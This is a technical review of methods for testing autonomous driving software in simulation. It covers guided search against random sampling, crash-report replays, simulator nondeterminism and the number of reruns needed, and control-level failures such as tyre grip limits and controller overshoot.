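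The guided search adds two ideas to simulated annealing. It first raises or lowers one of the four parameters by a random amount, favouring the kinds of change that have led to dangerous runs before. It updates the weight *w* of each kind with the rule *w*(new) = (1 − *ρ*)·*w*(old) + *ρ*·*s*/*u*, where *s* is the score for that kind of change, *u* is how often the search has used it, and *ρ* sets how quickly the weight adapts. The search then chooses one of the two nearest combinations that it has not yet run. This "variable neighbourhood" step avoids repeated runs and lets the search work outwards from a crash, one grid point at a time. The search then runs the scenario in the LGSVL simulator and applies the acceptance rule with the change in time to collision as *Δ*.

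Zhou compared this search with a genetic algorithm, random sampling and a version of the search that lacks the neighbourhood step. Zhou reports a budget of 11,000 runs for each. The table shows the share of runs that ended in each category and Zhou's coverage figures. We calculated the "implied total" columns ourselves and explain them in the next paragraphs.

| Method | Crash runs | Crash coverage | Implied total of crashes | Risk-free runs | Risk-free coverage | Implied total of risk-free scenarios |
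|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guided search | 23.02% | 96.83% | 2,620 | 16.00% | 3.57% | 49,300 |
| Without neighbourhood step | 13.61% | 78.09% | 1,920 | 48.75% | 14.84% | 36,100 |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.47% | 77.25% | 1,920 | 43.07% | 13.11% | 36,100 |
| Random sampling | 4.37% | 25.05% | 1,920 | 81.33% | 24.76% | 36,100 |

In the first column, the full search found a crash in 23 per cent of its runs, against 4 per cent for random sampling. The neighbourhood step accounts for much of that gap, because without it the search did about as well as the genetic algorithm.

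The coverage figures are harder to interpret because one row doesn't match the others. Zhou defines crash coverage as the crashes one method found divided by the crashes all four methods found together, so dividing a method's crashes by its coverage should give the same total in every row. Random sampling, for example, found crashes in 4.37 per cent of 11,000 runs, or about 481, and 481 divided by 0.2505 is about 1,920. Three rows give that total, but the full search gives 2,620. Its figures would match the others only if it had made about 8,070 runs instead of 11,000.

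The risk-free column has a bigger problem. It implies about 36,100 different scenarios, but the four methods together made at most 20,800 risk-free runs. They cannot have found more different scenarios than they ran, so Zhou must have used some denominator other than the union of their results. Zhou may have counted every scenario in a smaller grid. The implied totals for all five categories add up to about 44,300 scenarios, and 11,000 random runs would cover about a quarter of those, which is close to random sampling's coverage in every category. But Zhou describes no such count, and the grid has 60,480 scenarios. The basis of the coverage figures is unclear, so they do not establish what share of all possible crashes the search found.

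The abstract also confusingly reports 84.00 per cent coverage of safety-critical scenarios. This figure equals the share of the full search's runs that fell into the four risky categories (23.02 + 14.46 + 12.08 + 34.44), not the share of all safety-critical scenarios that the search found.

The main finding holds despite these problems. If the full search made 11,000 runs, it found about 2,530 crashes, compared with 480 for random sampling. If it made 8,070, it found about 1,860, still almost four times as many as random sampling and in fewer runs.

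It is less clear what we can learn about Apollo from those crashes. In the hardest corner of the grid, Apollo travels at 16.5 m/s and starts 13.5 metres behind a car that is doing 5.5 m/s and braking. If Apollo stays in its lane, it has to brake immediately at about 6.3 m/s² to avoid contact. A half-second delay raises that to about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A search that minimises time to collision moves directly towards this corner. Zhou also adds random noise to the front car's braking at every time step, and the search never repeats a scenario, so each "crash" or "near-crash" label rests on one noisy run.

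### Counting crashes and counting kinds of crash

Other experiments on Apollo gave similar results. In *AV-FUZZER*, the genetic algorithm found 13 scenarios in which Apollo's vehicle crashed. In the same amount of time, random changes found one, and adaptive stress testing, which trains a machine-learning model to choose the tests, found five. The ratio of 13 to one is imprecise because the random method could have found zero or three by chance. Li and colleagues also sorted the 13 scenarios into five types by the software problem that caused them. Their tool found all five types within 20 hours, while existing techniques found at most two in 200 hours.

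Distinguishing types of crash matters especially for a guided search, which can find the same crash over and over. Chen and colleagues examined 100 consecutive runs of AV-FUZZER and found that nearly all the collisions were of one type. A fitness function based on closeness to a collision favours scenarios already close to one, so their descendants fill the population and the search stops exploring other kinds of scenario.

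Their own method first searches for scenarios with many conflicts, then tries to turn those conflicts into collisions. In the first stage, it looks for cars that cross the same spot at very different times and changes their speed, for example from 10 to 11 m/s, until they arrive closer together in time. The second stage makes smaller changes just before the vehicles meet. It scores each scenario by how short the conflict times are, both on average and in the most dangerous conflict.

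They ran each method on Apollo 7.0 for 1,600 runs, three times over, on a straight road with two other cars. They counted only collisions that Apollo caused. The averages were:

| Method | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 310 | 11 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 |
| Second stage only, with random changes | 123 | 4 |
| AV-FUZZER | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT, another genetic algorithm | 266 | 9 |

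AV-FUZZER and the two-stage method found nearly the same number of collisions, but the two-stage method found more than twice as many types of collision. Zhou's study reports only total collisions. Its search moves to the nearest untested grid point, so many of its crashes probably differ by half a metre per second or one metre of distance, and one weakness in Apollo could explain a large share of them.

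The method in the row with random changes is a guided search with random steps, because it keeps the most dangerous scenario from each round and builds on it. The 123 collisions therefore show what targeted changes add to a guided search, but not how guided search compares with random sampling.

The results also depend on how long the test lasts. MOSAT reached its first collision after 7 runs on average, against 12 for the two-stage method. The two-stage method kept finding new types until run 1,045, while MOSAT stopped finding new ones after about 800 runs. A tester with time for 50 runs might reasonably choose MOSAT.

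### When guidance adds little

In the same number of runs, a guided search can find at most 1/*p* times as many failures as random variants, where *p* is the share of random variants that fail. For Zhou's scenario, *p* is 4.37 per cent, so the limit is about 23 times, and the search achieved about five. If 80 per cent of random variants fail, the limit is 1.25. The Autoware variants "consistently" broke the intended traffic rules, so guidance could hardly have increased the number of runs that broke them. It might still have helped to find a different failure, with a fitness function designed for that purpose.

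A search also needs a score that improves gradually as it gets closer to a failure. Viswanadha and colleagues tested this on a four-way intersection with up to five other cars, where the ego vehicle had to stay at least five metres from each. When they treated the five distances as separate goals ranked by priority, the bandit sampler found violations of four, or all five when it ran several simulations in parallel. Without the ranking, it found violations of three, or four in parallel. When they merged the goals, so that a run failed only if the ego vehicle came too close to all five cars, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures.

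A comment in Scenic's code suggests why. Scenic gives a positive score to scenes that it rejects so that the cross-entropy sampler will not update its probabilities. This implies that, by default, the sampler learns only from failures. Until it finds one, it does no better than random sampling, so it is unlikely to find failures that are too rare for a random sampler to find within the budget.

Guidance helped on simpler goals. Viswanadha and colleagues ran seven scenarios based on NHTSA's list of common situations before a crash, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, for 30 minutes each in CARLA. A run failed if the centres of two vehicles came within five metres. The cross-entropy sampler found the most failures, but its points clustered in a few places. The bandit sampler found slightly fewer failures and a more varied set. The Halton sampler found the fewest but covered the parameter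 ranges most evenly. The paper does not name the software that drove the ego vehicle, so this comparison of samplers may not carry over to a full ADS.

Unguided samples also allow an estimate of how often variants fail, and Viswanadha and colleagues calculated the margin of error of that estimate for the Halton runs. Running five simulations at once produced 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in the same time and cut the margin of error roughly in half. A tester with spare computers can thus get a speedup from plain parallel sampling similar to the one Zhou's search achieved by choosing its runs well, and the two methods can be combined.

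Random sampling did not find as many failures as the best guided search in any of these experiments. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the experiments come from researchers who were presenting a new search method and chose the scenarios, fitness function and competing methods themselves.

### The missing comparison with a fixed replay

If the software fails in a share *p* of the variants, a fixed replay that is no more likely to fail than any other variant has a chance *p* of showing a failure.

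*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* shows how low that chance can be. In its scenario, Apollo turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The variants differ in how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). VerifAI ran 1,294 variants, and in 2 per cent of them the car came too close to the pedestrian. At that rate, one random variant would have a 2 per cent chance of exposing the problem, and 100 random variants would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one that did.

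The unsafe runs formed one main cluster, with others scattered where the pedestrian started late. According to the study, no simple relation linked the parameters to the danger, and a few manually chosen tests could not have revealed the pattern. This is good evidence for varying the parameters, but the scenario did not come from a crash report. A faithful reconstruction of a real crash may be a much harder test than a random choice of parameters, since at least one driver has already crashed in that situation.

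*Txt2Sce* comes closest to the missing comparison. It turns reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles in California into 33 fixed scenarios, then builds new ones from them by making one change at a time, such as changing the weather or adding a vehicle or a braking manoeuvre. The values come from random draws, lists and the map, without feedback from earlier runs, so this is sampling. *Txt2Sce* reports 1,788 unexpected behaviours by Autoware in 1,832 scenarios. Most were jerky driving, and 179 were collisions, or about one for every ten scenarios.

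The study does not report separately how Autoware handled the 33 seeds, so it cannot show how many of these behaviours a replay of the seeds would have revealed. All the seeds have sunny weather, but 73.7 per cent of the 179 collisions (about 130) happened in rain or fog. Some of those scenarios might have ended in a collision in sunshine too, and the study does not report how many of its scenarios were wet or foggy. There were only about half as many scenarios with two other road users as with one, but they produced 62.5 per cent of the collisions, so a collision was at least three times as likely in each of them.

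These variants also change the scenario more than those in the Autoware crash-report study. Changing a speed from 10 to 11 m/s leaves the crash recognisable, but adding a second vehicle creates a situation the report did not describe. A failure in such a variant may be real and important without being evidence about the original crash.

*CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a search for the opposite purpose, to get the fixed reconstruction right. Language models read the crash report and its sketch and build a scenario with blanks for the numbers. A genetic algorithm then looks for values that bring the vehicles in the crash together, keep everyone else apart and preserve the order of events. On 50 reports from NHTSA, 92 per cent of the resulting scenarios contained a crash, compared with 8 per cent when a language model wrote the whole scenario by itself.

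A scenario fitted in this way would be a fairer fixed replay than one with guessed numbers. The main experiments in *CrashAgent* measure only how well the scenarios match the reports. They do not test driving software, so the paper offers a way to build a fixed replay but no results from running one against driving software. The tool can also search for nearby values at which the crash no longer happens. Li and colleagues use these to check which driver caused the crash, and a tester could use them to find how far a variant can move from the original before the danger disappears.

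SoVAR, a 2024 tool, also belongs to this group. According to *CrashAgent*, it turns crash reports into scenarios on existing road maps and uses them to evaluate driving systems. *Txt2Sce* reports that SoVAR depends on LGSVL, a simulator that has not been actively maintained since 2022. Neither account of SoVAR compares results for a fixed reconstruction with results for its variants.

One experiment does test whether starting from real crashes helps a search. Chen and colleagues compared their two-stage method, which began with random traffic, with LeGEND, which builds its scenarios from accident reports before searching. Both tested Apollo on a full map of San Francisco for 1,600 runs:

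| | Two-stage search from random traffic | LeGEND, from accident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 178 | 110 |
| Types of collision | 13 | 11 |
| Runs until the first collision | 20 | 11 |
| Runs per collision | 9 | 15 |

Starting from crash reports gave LeGEND an early lead, but the search that started from random traffic overtook it. The two tools differ in their search methods as well as their starting points, so this result does not show that crash reports are useless to a search. Chen and colleagues also note that LeGEND might do better with more varied reports. A cleaner test would run the same search once from crash reports and once from random traffic.

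Comparing results across papers cannot fill these gaps, because each study has its own scenarios, fitness and definition of a failure. The studies by Zhou, Li (*AV-FUZZER*), Chen and their colleagues also all used Apollo in LGSVL, so their results may not hold for Autoware in CARLA. *Drivora*, which runs five search methods on 12 driving systems in CARLA, would let a tester keep the simulator and these other factors constant. Its developers plan systematic experiments but have so far published only demonstrations. A fixed replay would be easy to add to such an experiment, since it needs no search.

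## Why can the same scenario pass once and crash the next time?

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) shows two runs of the same test in CARLA, with nothing changed between them. Both start with a car driving behind a bicycle, controlled by Pylot, a modular driving system. The car avoids the bicycle in one run and hits it in the other.

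The same scenario can pass once and crash the next time because the driving software and the simulator each run many programs at once, and the order in which those programs finish varies. Huai (2026) notes that driving systems take different paths even when a tester repeats the same scenario. A single replay therefore shows only one possible outcome.

### When modules read their messages

Autoware's modules exchange messages through Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a set of programs for building robots. According to Autoware's *Task scheduling*, many modules run their main calculation at fixed intervals and use the newest messages available. The messages a module uses therefore depend on how fast the other modules have worked.

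Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026), in *One Behavior, Out of Order*, give an example of how small timing differences can change a run. A camera takes an image every 10 milliseconds, a detector looks for objects in each image, and a planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest objects. In one run, the planner's command at 40 milliseconds uses image 3. In another, the detector takes slightly longer, so the same command uses image 2. If two cars approach each other at a combined 20 m/s, the planner places the other car 20 centimetres farther away in the second run than in the first. If the command based on image 2 causes a fault, a rerun that uses image 3 may not reproduce it.

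Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. *Xronos* (2022) describes a case in Autoware.Auto, an earlier Autoware project, where the planner received the car's gear and its velocity as separate messages. If the car switches from driving forwards to reversing and the new velocity arrives before the new gear, the planner calculates a path for a car that is in forward gear but moving backwards.

A third cause is that each module's timer starts when the module starts, so the offset between, say, the planning and control timers can change each time the software launches (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*).

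These effects also occur without a simulator. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) fed the same recorded lidar data to a program that estimates a vehicle's movement, 100 times on each of several processors. Every run gave the same result on one desktop processor, but the error varied noticeably between runs on two server processors. On a small ARM chip, the program could not keep up and lost track of the vehicle.

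Sagmeister and colleagues then ran the modules one at a time in a fixed order, and moved simulated time forward only when all of them had finished. The lidar program now gave identical results on every processor. An artificial benchmark designed to be sensitive to ordering also gave identical results in 600 runs on six processors. Huang and colleagues reach the same goal by fixing when each module reads and writes, and Teper and colleagues by running the modules on a logical clock.

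Fixing the order makes a test repeatable, but it can also hide faults. A car running ordinary ROS 2 on the road will still sometimes plan from image 2, and a test that always uses image 3 will never show what happens then. Sagmeister and colleagues partly address this by adding chosen delays to messages, so that a tester can vary the timing on purpose, as they would a speed or a gap.

### Physics and rendering in a game engine

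CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which calculates movement and draws pictures fast enough for video games. Players don't need the same action to have exactly the same result every time, so engine developers favour speed over repeatability.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews possible causes of these differences between runs. Some engines set the length of each physics time step based on how long the last frame took to draw, so the simulated physics differs between a busy computer and an idle one. A fixed time step removes that problem, but the engine still splits its work among many processor cores, and the order in which they finish can vary.

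Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding makes runs differ only when something else changes the order, since the same operations in the same order always produce the same error.

They then measured the effect in CARLA 0.9.6 at a T-junction, with a fixed time step and synchronous mode. No driving software took part. The cars and pedestrians followed set routes, so any variation came from the simulator and the computer. They repeated each scenario 1,000 times and calculated how far each road user's position spread around its average path (the standard deviation, at its worst moment):

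| Scenario | Largest spread, all conditions | Largest spread before any collision, computer at most 75% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

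Collisions and a heavily loaded computer caused most of the variation between runs. In one scenario, the behavior of a car that was not in the collision also began to vary about five seconds after the crash. Chance and colleagues recommend ending a test at the first collision, because what happens afterward varies too much to trust.

### How a small difference becomes a crash

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² for a stationary car and stops 30 centimetres short of it. If it starts braking 50 milliseconds later, it travels another half metre before braking and hits the car at about 1.8 m/s, or 6 km/h. If the original gap were two metres, the vehicle would still stop in time despite the delay. Small timing differences therefore change the outcome mainly in scenarios that are already close to a failure, which are the scenarios that a guided search collects.

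In a closed loop, a small difference at one step carries over into every later step. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, describe how small differences in rounding, scheduling and timing build up over a run. They tested methods for shortening failing tests on a lift controller, a mobile robot and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which fits this explanation because a shorter test leaves less room for chance events.

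Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin measured how differences between runs build up in CARLA and in MetaDrive, a lighter open-source simulator, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). They recorded what the driving software sensed and commanded at every step, compared two runs of the same scenario item by item, and multiplied the similarities together. In CARLA, the average product fell below 10 per cent after 12 simulated seconds. In MetaDrive, it was still 95.4 per cent after 120 seconds.

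The CARLA figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because small differences multiply. At 20 steps a second, a 12-second run contains 480 items, and if each is 99.5 per cent similar, the product is 9 per cent. Two runs can score that low and still look alike to a viewer. Testers care about whether the verdict changes.

### Randomness that a seed can fix

Some variation is deliberate. A simulator may drop a few lidar points at random to imitate a real sensor, or draw the other drivers' manoeuvres from a probability distribution. Zhou's random changes to the front car's braking are another example. The program draws its random numbers from a sequence that depends on a starting value, the seed, so a tester who reuses the seed gets the same random choices again.

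A random seed doesn't affect which processor core finishes first. Amini and colleagues fixed the seeds for CARLA's traffic and traffic lights, gave each of the other cars a fixed model, and ran the simulators in synchronous mode, but test verdicts still changed from run to run.

The seed also doesn't control every random choice. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) report in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* that CARLA's pedestrians move at random even when the seed stays the same. Amini and colleagues noticed that CARLA and BeamNG, another driving simulator, add noise to each camera image, which may contribute to the differences between runs.

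### How often results change in CARLA and MetaDrive

Osikowicz and colleagues ran every scenario ten times:

| | CARLA 0.9.15 | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera, lidar and speed data | A small neural network supplied with the simulator |
| Scenarios | 220 from the Bench2Drive benchmark, each about 150 m long with one dangerous event | 1,000 that the simulator generated |
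| Total runs | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| Flaky scenarios | 96 (43.6%) | 3 (0.3%) |

In one study, a scenario counts as flaky if the number of violations of any safety rule differs between runs. This definition covers more than switches between pass and fail. In one of the study's flakiest scenarios, a car on a motorway cuts in front of the ego vehicle. In one run, the collision is severe and the ego vehicle has to stop. In another, the other car is further back, the impact is milder and the ego vehicle finishes its route. Both runs fail a simple no-collision rule, so the verdict is stable even though the scenario is flaky. If a pass means no violations at all, the share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail within ten runs is at most 43.6 per cent, and probably lower.

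The two columns differ in driving software and scenarios as well as in simulator, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator. Bench2Drive consists of dangerous events, where small differences are most likely to matter.

The result does fit an earlier one from the same team. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025) reports that 31.3 per cent of 128 scenarios were flaky in an older version of CARLA, and none in MetaDrive. In one of the flaky scenarios, the ego vehicle meets a red car at a four-way stop. Across runs, it got through safely, hit the red car, became stuck facing it, or became stuck and then drove on, colliding several times.

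Osikowicz and colleagues looked for the first sensor reading or command that differed between two runs. They attributed the difference to the simulator if a sensor reading differed first, and to the driving software if a command did. In CARLA, all 220 scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three sensor readings, or 0.15 seconds. They conclude that the main cause is the way the simulator sets up the scenario. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, but most of these also diverged early, 58 of them at the first or second reading.

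This method shows where two runs first differ, but the important difference may start later. Noise in the first camera image would count as a divergence even if every car stood in the same place. Once two runs have diverged, the method cannot detect anything that drives them further apart, such as the collisions and heavy computer load that Chance and colleagues identified. Better set-up code might make CARLA much more repeatable, as Osikowicz and colleagues suggest, but their data cannot show by how much.

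They also list more general possible causes, including parallel tasks, rounding, code that relies on real time instead of simulated time, and the game engine.

Flakiness affected some safety rules more than others. For each flaky CARLA scenario, Osikowicz and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the number of violations of each rule over the ten runs. A scenario with one collision in one of its ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.3. The average was 0.47 for driving much slower than the surrounding traffic and 0.32 for collisions with other vehicles. It was below 0.1 for every other rule, and zero for running stop signs and leaving the route.

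Most crash-based tests look for vehicle collisions, so this variation is a problem for them. Part of it may come from miscounting, though, because CARLA 0.9.15 has a known issue with its collision detection.

Safa and colleagues used the same CARLA version for some of their Autoware tests, but the 43.6 per cent figure does not apply directly to them. TransFuser++ waits for the simulator at each step, whereas Autoware adds its own message timing, which could make its results less stable. But TransFuser++, as an end-to-end neural network, may be more sensitive to small changes in an image than a modular system like Autoware. The Autoware study reports no reruns of individual variants, so its rate is unknown.

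### An earlier study of five set-ups

Amini and colleagues compared five combinations of simulator and driving software. They generated 1,000 random tests for each (100 for Transfuser, an end-to-end neural network, because its runs were slow) and ran every test ten times. The table shows the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others:

| Set-up | Staying in lane | Distance to vehicles | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
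|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, one car on a one-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

The rate for the flakiest rule ranged from 1 to 74 per cent. The empty one-lane road was by far the most stable BeamNG set-up, which suggests that traffic and complicated maps cause most of the variation. Amini and colleagues attribute Pylot's lower rates partly to its modular design, in which a conventional controller may smooth out errors from the neural networks. Autoware also has a separate controller, so it might benefit in the same way.

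They next tested whether reruns reveal more failures. A random search ran each test once, and a second search ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. Each search covered 1,000 tests. The table gives the number of tests that failed with one run and with ten:

| Set-up | Staying in lane | Distance to vehicles | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 203 → 611 | 0 → 645 | 122 → 888 | 225 → 489 |
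| CARLA, Pylot | 0 → 12 | 19 → 66 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 240 → 669 | 712 → 744 | 325 → 328 | 129 → 227 |

Amini and colleagues summarise the result as 12 to 888 failures, but those are the totals with ten runs. Where there were extra failures, they numbered from 3 to 766.

Some of these figures conflict. If 645 tests with CARLA's autopilot came too close to another vehicle at least once in ten runs, at least 645 of the 10,000 runs failed. A search that ran 1,000 tests once should then have found about 65 failures, but it found none. All four BeamNG totals (669, 744, 328 and 227) match the number of tests that the study lists as having changed verdict, which would mean that every test that ever failed also passed at least once. This is hard to believe for fixed objects, where one run found 325 failures and ten runs found 328. The 74 per cent figure may instead be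 the share of tests that failed at least once.

The broader finding that the same test can pass on one run and fail on another still holds. In BeamNG's lane-keeping tests, running each test ten times found 429 more failures than running it once, so roughly 43 per cent of the tests must have both passed and failed. Pylot's results show a smaller effect in the same direction.

### How many runs are enough?

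If a scenario fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Chance of failure per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 11% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 0.3% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 13.5% |

If a scenario crashes one time in five, a single replay has an 80 per cent chance of missing the crash. The third row matches an early experiment by Chance and colleagues, in which three of 1,000 runs deviated by more than about 10 centimetres and the rest hardly at all. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74 per cent chance of seeing none of the large deviations.

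The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when all *n* runs pass. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the scenario fails in less than about 3/*n* of runs. After 2,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.15 per cent. After ten, the exact limit is 26 per cent, which is too high to give much assurance when the failure is a crash.

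Ten runs also miss many flaky scenarios. One that crashes 5 per cent of the time looks stable in 60 per cent of ten-run checks. Some of the 124 CARLA scenarios that Osikowicz and colleagues found stable may therefore have rare outcomes that did not occur in ten runs. Before a study, they recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, and using more runs for scenarios with many different outcomes.

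Reruns compete with new variants for the same computer time. Suppose that one in ten variants of a crash fails in 20 per cent of runs and the others never fail. A tester with 100 runs can spend them in three ways:

| Use of 100 runs | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 100 variants, one run each | 13% |
| 10 variants, ten runs each | 39% |
| One fixed replay, 100 runs | 90% |

The last row again assumes that the replay is no more likely to be vulnerable than any other variant. New variants are, on average, at least as likely as reruns to reveal at least one failure. Reruns are needed to measure how often a particular variant fails and to tell whether a failure was a rare accident of timing.

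Chance crashes can mislead a guided search. If 100 equally safe scenarios each crash in 1 per cent of runs, a search that runs each once will on average see one crash. It will then concentrate on scenarios similar to the one that crashed, even though that one is no more dangerous than the other 99. Rerunning the scenarios that look most dangerous before generating variations of them reduces this waste.

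Repeating tests takes a long time in a detailed simulator. The CARLA runs that Foster and colleagues collected took about 13 minutes each on average, so 2,000 of them would take one computer 18 days. Amini and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the first run which tests were worth repeating. For Pylot, this cut the number of runs from 10,000 to 3,631, although the worst results were less extreme than those from running every test ten times.

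Running several simulations at once also saves time, but on a single computer it raises the load, and Chance and colleagues found that cars' paths become less repeatable when the load exceeds about 75 per cent. The failure probability may then differ from that on a quiet machine, while the formula assumes that it stays the same. Rerunning a scenario on one computer also can't show what happens on another. Sagmeister and colleagues found that all 100 runs of the lidar program agreed on a desktop processor, and that the results varied only when they moved the same software to different hardware.

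## How do control-level failures arise, and why can a single replay miss them?

In a control-level failure, the vehicle doesn't follow an acceptable plan. Tests of driving software have documented four causes: the controller requests more than the tyres can deliver, its corrections overshoot, the path reaches the controller late or never, or the vehicle responds late to commands. Whether any of these ends in a crash depends on speed, grip and delay. A single replay tries only one combination of speed and grip, so it can miss a crash that would happen at another.

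### From a planned path to the pedals

A planned trajectory gives a target speed for each point on the path. To hold that speed, many controllers use the PID rule (short for proportional, integral, derivative):

*u* = *K*ₚ · *e* + *K*ᵢ · ∫*e* d*t* + *K*ₔ · d*e*/d*t*

Here *u* is the command and *e* is the error, the target speed minus the actual speed. The first term responds to the current error, the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. The three *K* values, called gains, set how strongly each term responds.

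*DynLimit* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulation benchmark for driving near the limits of grip, uses gains of 0.25, 0.05 and 0, plus a constant throttle of 0.15. If the target is 10 m/s and the car is doing 9 m/s, the controller first requests 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40 of full throttle. If the car stays 1 m/s too slow for two seconds, perhaps because it is going uphill, the accumulated error reaches 2 and the second term adds another 0.10.

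Autoware's speed controller relies less on the error. It starts from the acceleration in the planned trajectory, adds a correction for the slope of the road, and uses PID only to remove the remaining error, according to TIER IV's *velocity controller design*. By default it issues a new command every 0.03 seconds (Autoware's *Trajectory Follower Nodes*). The adapter described earlier then looks up the pedal value for the commanded acceleration. If the lookup tables don't match the vehicle, for instance because of a heavy load, the car accelerates more or less than commanded, and the feedback has to make up the difference. Autoware provides a calibration tool for developers who don't know their vehicle's tables.

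Steering needs a separate rule. One of the simplest is pure pursuit, which aims the car at a point on the path a fixed distance ahead:

*δ* = arctan(2 · *l* · *e* / *h*²)

Here *δ* is the steering angle, *l* the distance between the axles, *h* the distance to the point ahead and *e* how far that point lies to the side of the car. With *l* = 2.8 metres, *h* = 12 metres and *e* = 0.5 metres, the wheels turn by 1.1 degrees. If *h* is 6 metres, they turn by 4.4 degrees. Looking a shorter distance ahead returns the car to its path sooner, but makes it easier to overshoot.

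Both rules need feedback on where the car is, how fast it is going and how far the wheels have turned, and these values have to change in response to the controller's commands.

### Commands that the tyres cannot deliver

A tyre can speed a car up, slow it down or turn it, but the combined force has a limit:

√(*F*ₓ² + *F*ᵧ²) ≤ *μ* · *N*

*F*ₓ is the driving or braking force, *F*ᵧ the sideways force, *N* the load pressing the tyre onto the road, and *μ* the friction coefficient. For the whole car, the combined acceleration cannot exceed roughly *μ* times 9.8 m/s². On a slippery road with *μ* = 0.4, the limit is 3.9 m/s², and a car cornering at 3 m/s² has only 2.5 m/s² left for braking. When the requested forces exceed the limit, the tyre model that Xiao and colleagues use shrinks both in proportion, so a car that brakes too hard in a bend also turns less than planned.

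*Txt2Sce* documents a control-level failure in Autoware. On some wet roads, the software kept issuing commands but the vehicle didn't move. When the researchers reproduced the failure, they found that the control module commanded high throttle and a large steering angle at the same time, which made the front wheels slip. They conclude that the control strategy doesn't check whether a command is feasible on a slippery road.

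Replaying the seeds would not have exposed the fault, because the tool drew friction coefficients between 0.2 and 0.5 only when it changed the seeds' sunny weather to rain. However, the researchers tested Autoware.ai, an older version of the software, and the fault left the vehicle standing still instead of causing a crash. They don't report how many of the 185 failures to start had this cause.

A speed controller can also use too little of the available grip. Xiao and colleagues made a simulated car stop before a line on roads with friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. On the 0.3 and 0.6 roads, the car stopped in time when stopping required up to 90 per cent of the available grip, and overran the line at 110 per cent. On the 0.9 road, it overran at 70 per cent, a deceleration of 6.2 m/s² when the tyres could have provided 8.8 m/s².

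Three different steering methods gave identical results in these tests, which Xiao and colleagues link to the speed controller that all three share. The controller's gains may explain the overruns. When the target speed is zero, the error equals the car's speed, so with a gain of 0.25 the controller commands full braking above 4 m/s but only about half braking at 2 m/s, easing off just before the line. This easing matters less on a slippery road, where even gentle braking can use up most of the grip.

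### Corrections that overshoot

A car can also leave its path while its tyres still have grip to spare. In another test, Xiao and colleagues had two steering controllers brake and steer around the same obstacle. The car using pure pursuit got past, but the car using the Stanley rule, which steers according to the car's heading and its distance from the path, hit the obstacle. Just before the impact, the two cars' sideways positions differed by one centimetre, but their headings differed by 13 degrees. None of the tyres on the car that crashed had used more than about 92 per cent of its grip.

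Delay makes overshooting much worse. In a simplified example, a car starts one metre to the left of its path, and at each step the controller moves it to the right by 1.1 times the measured error. With up-to-date measurements, the error goes from 1 metre to −0.1 and then 0.01, so the car settles almost at once. If each measurement arrives one step late, the errors are 1, 1, −0.1, −1.2, −1.1, 0.2 and 1.4 metres, and the swings keep growing because the controller is responding to the previous step's error. If the controller moves the car by only 0.5 times the measured error, the car still overshoots by 25 centimetres with the delay, but then settles.

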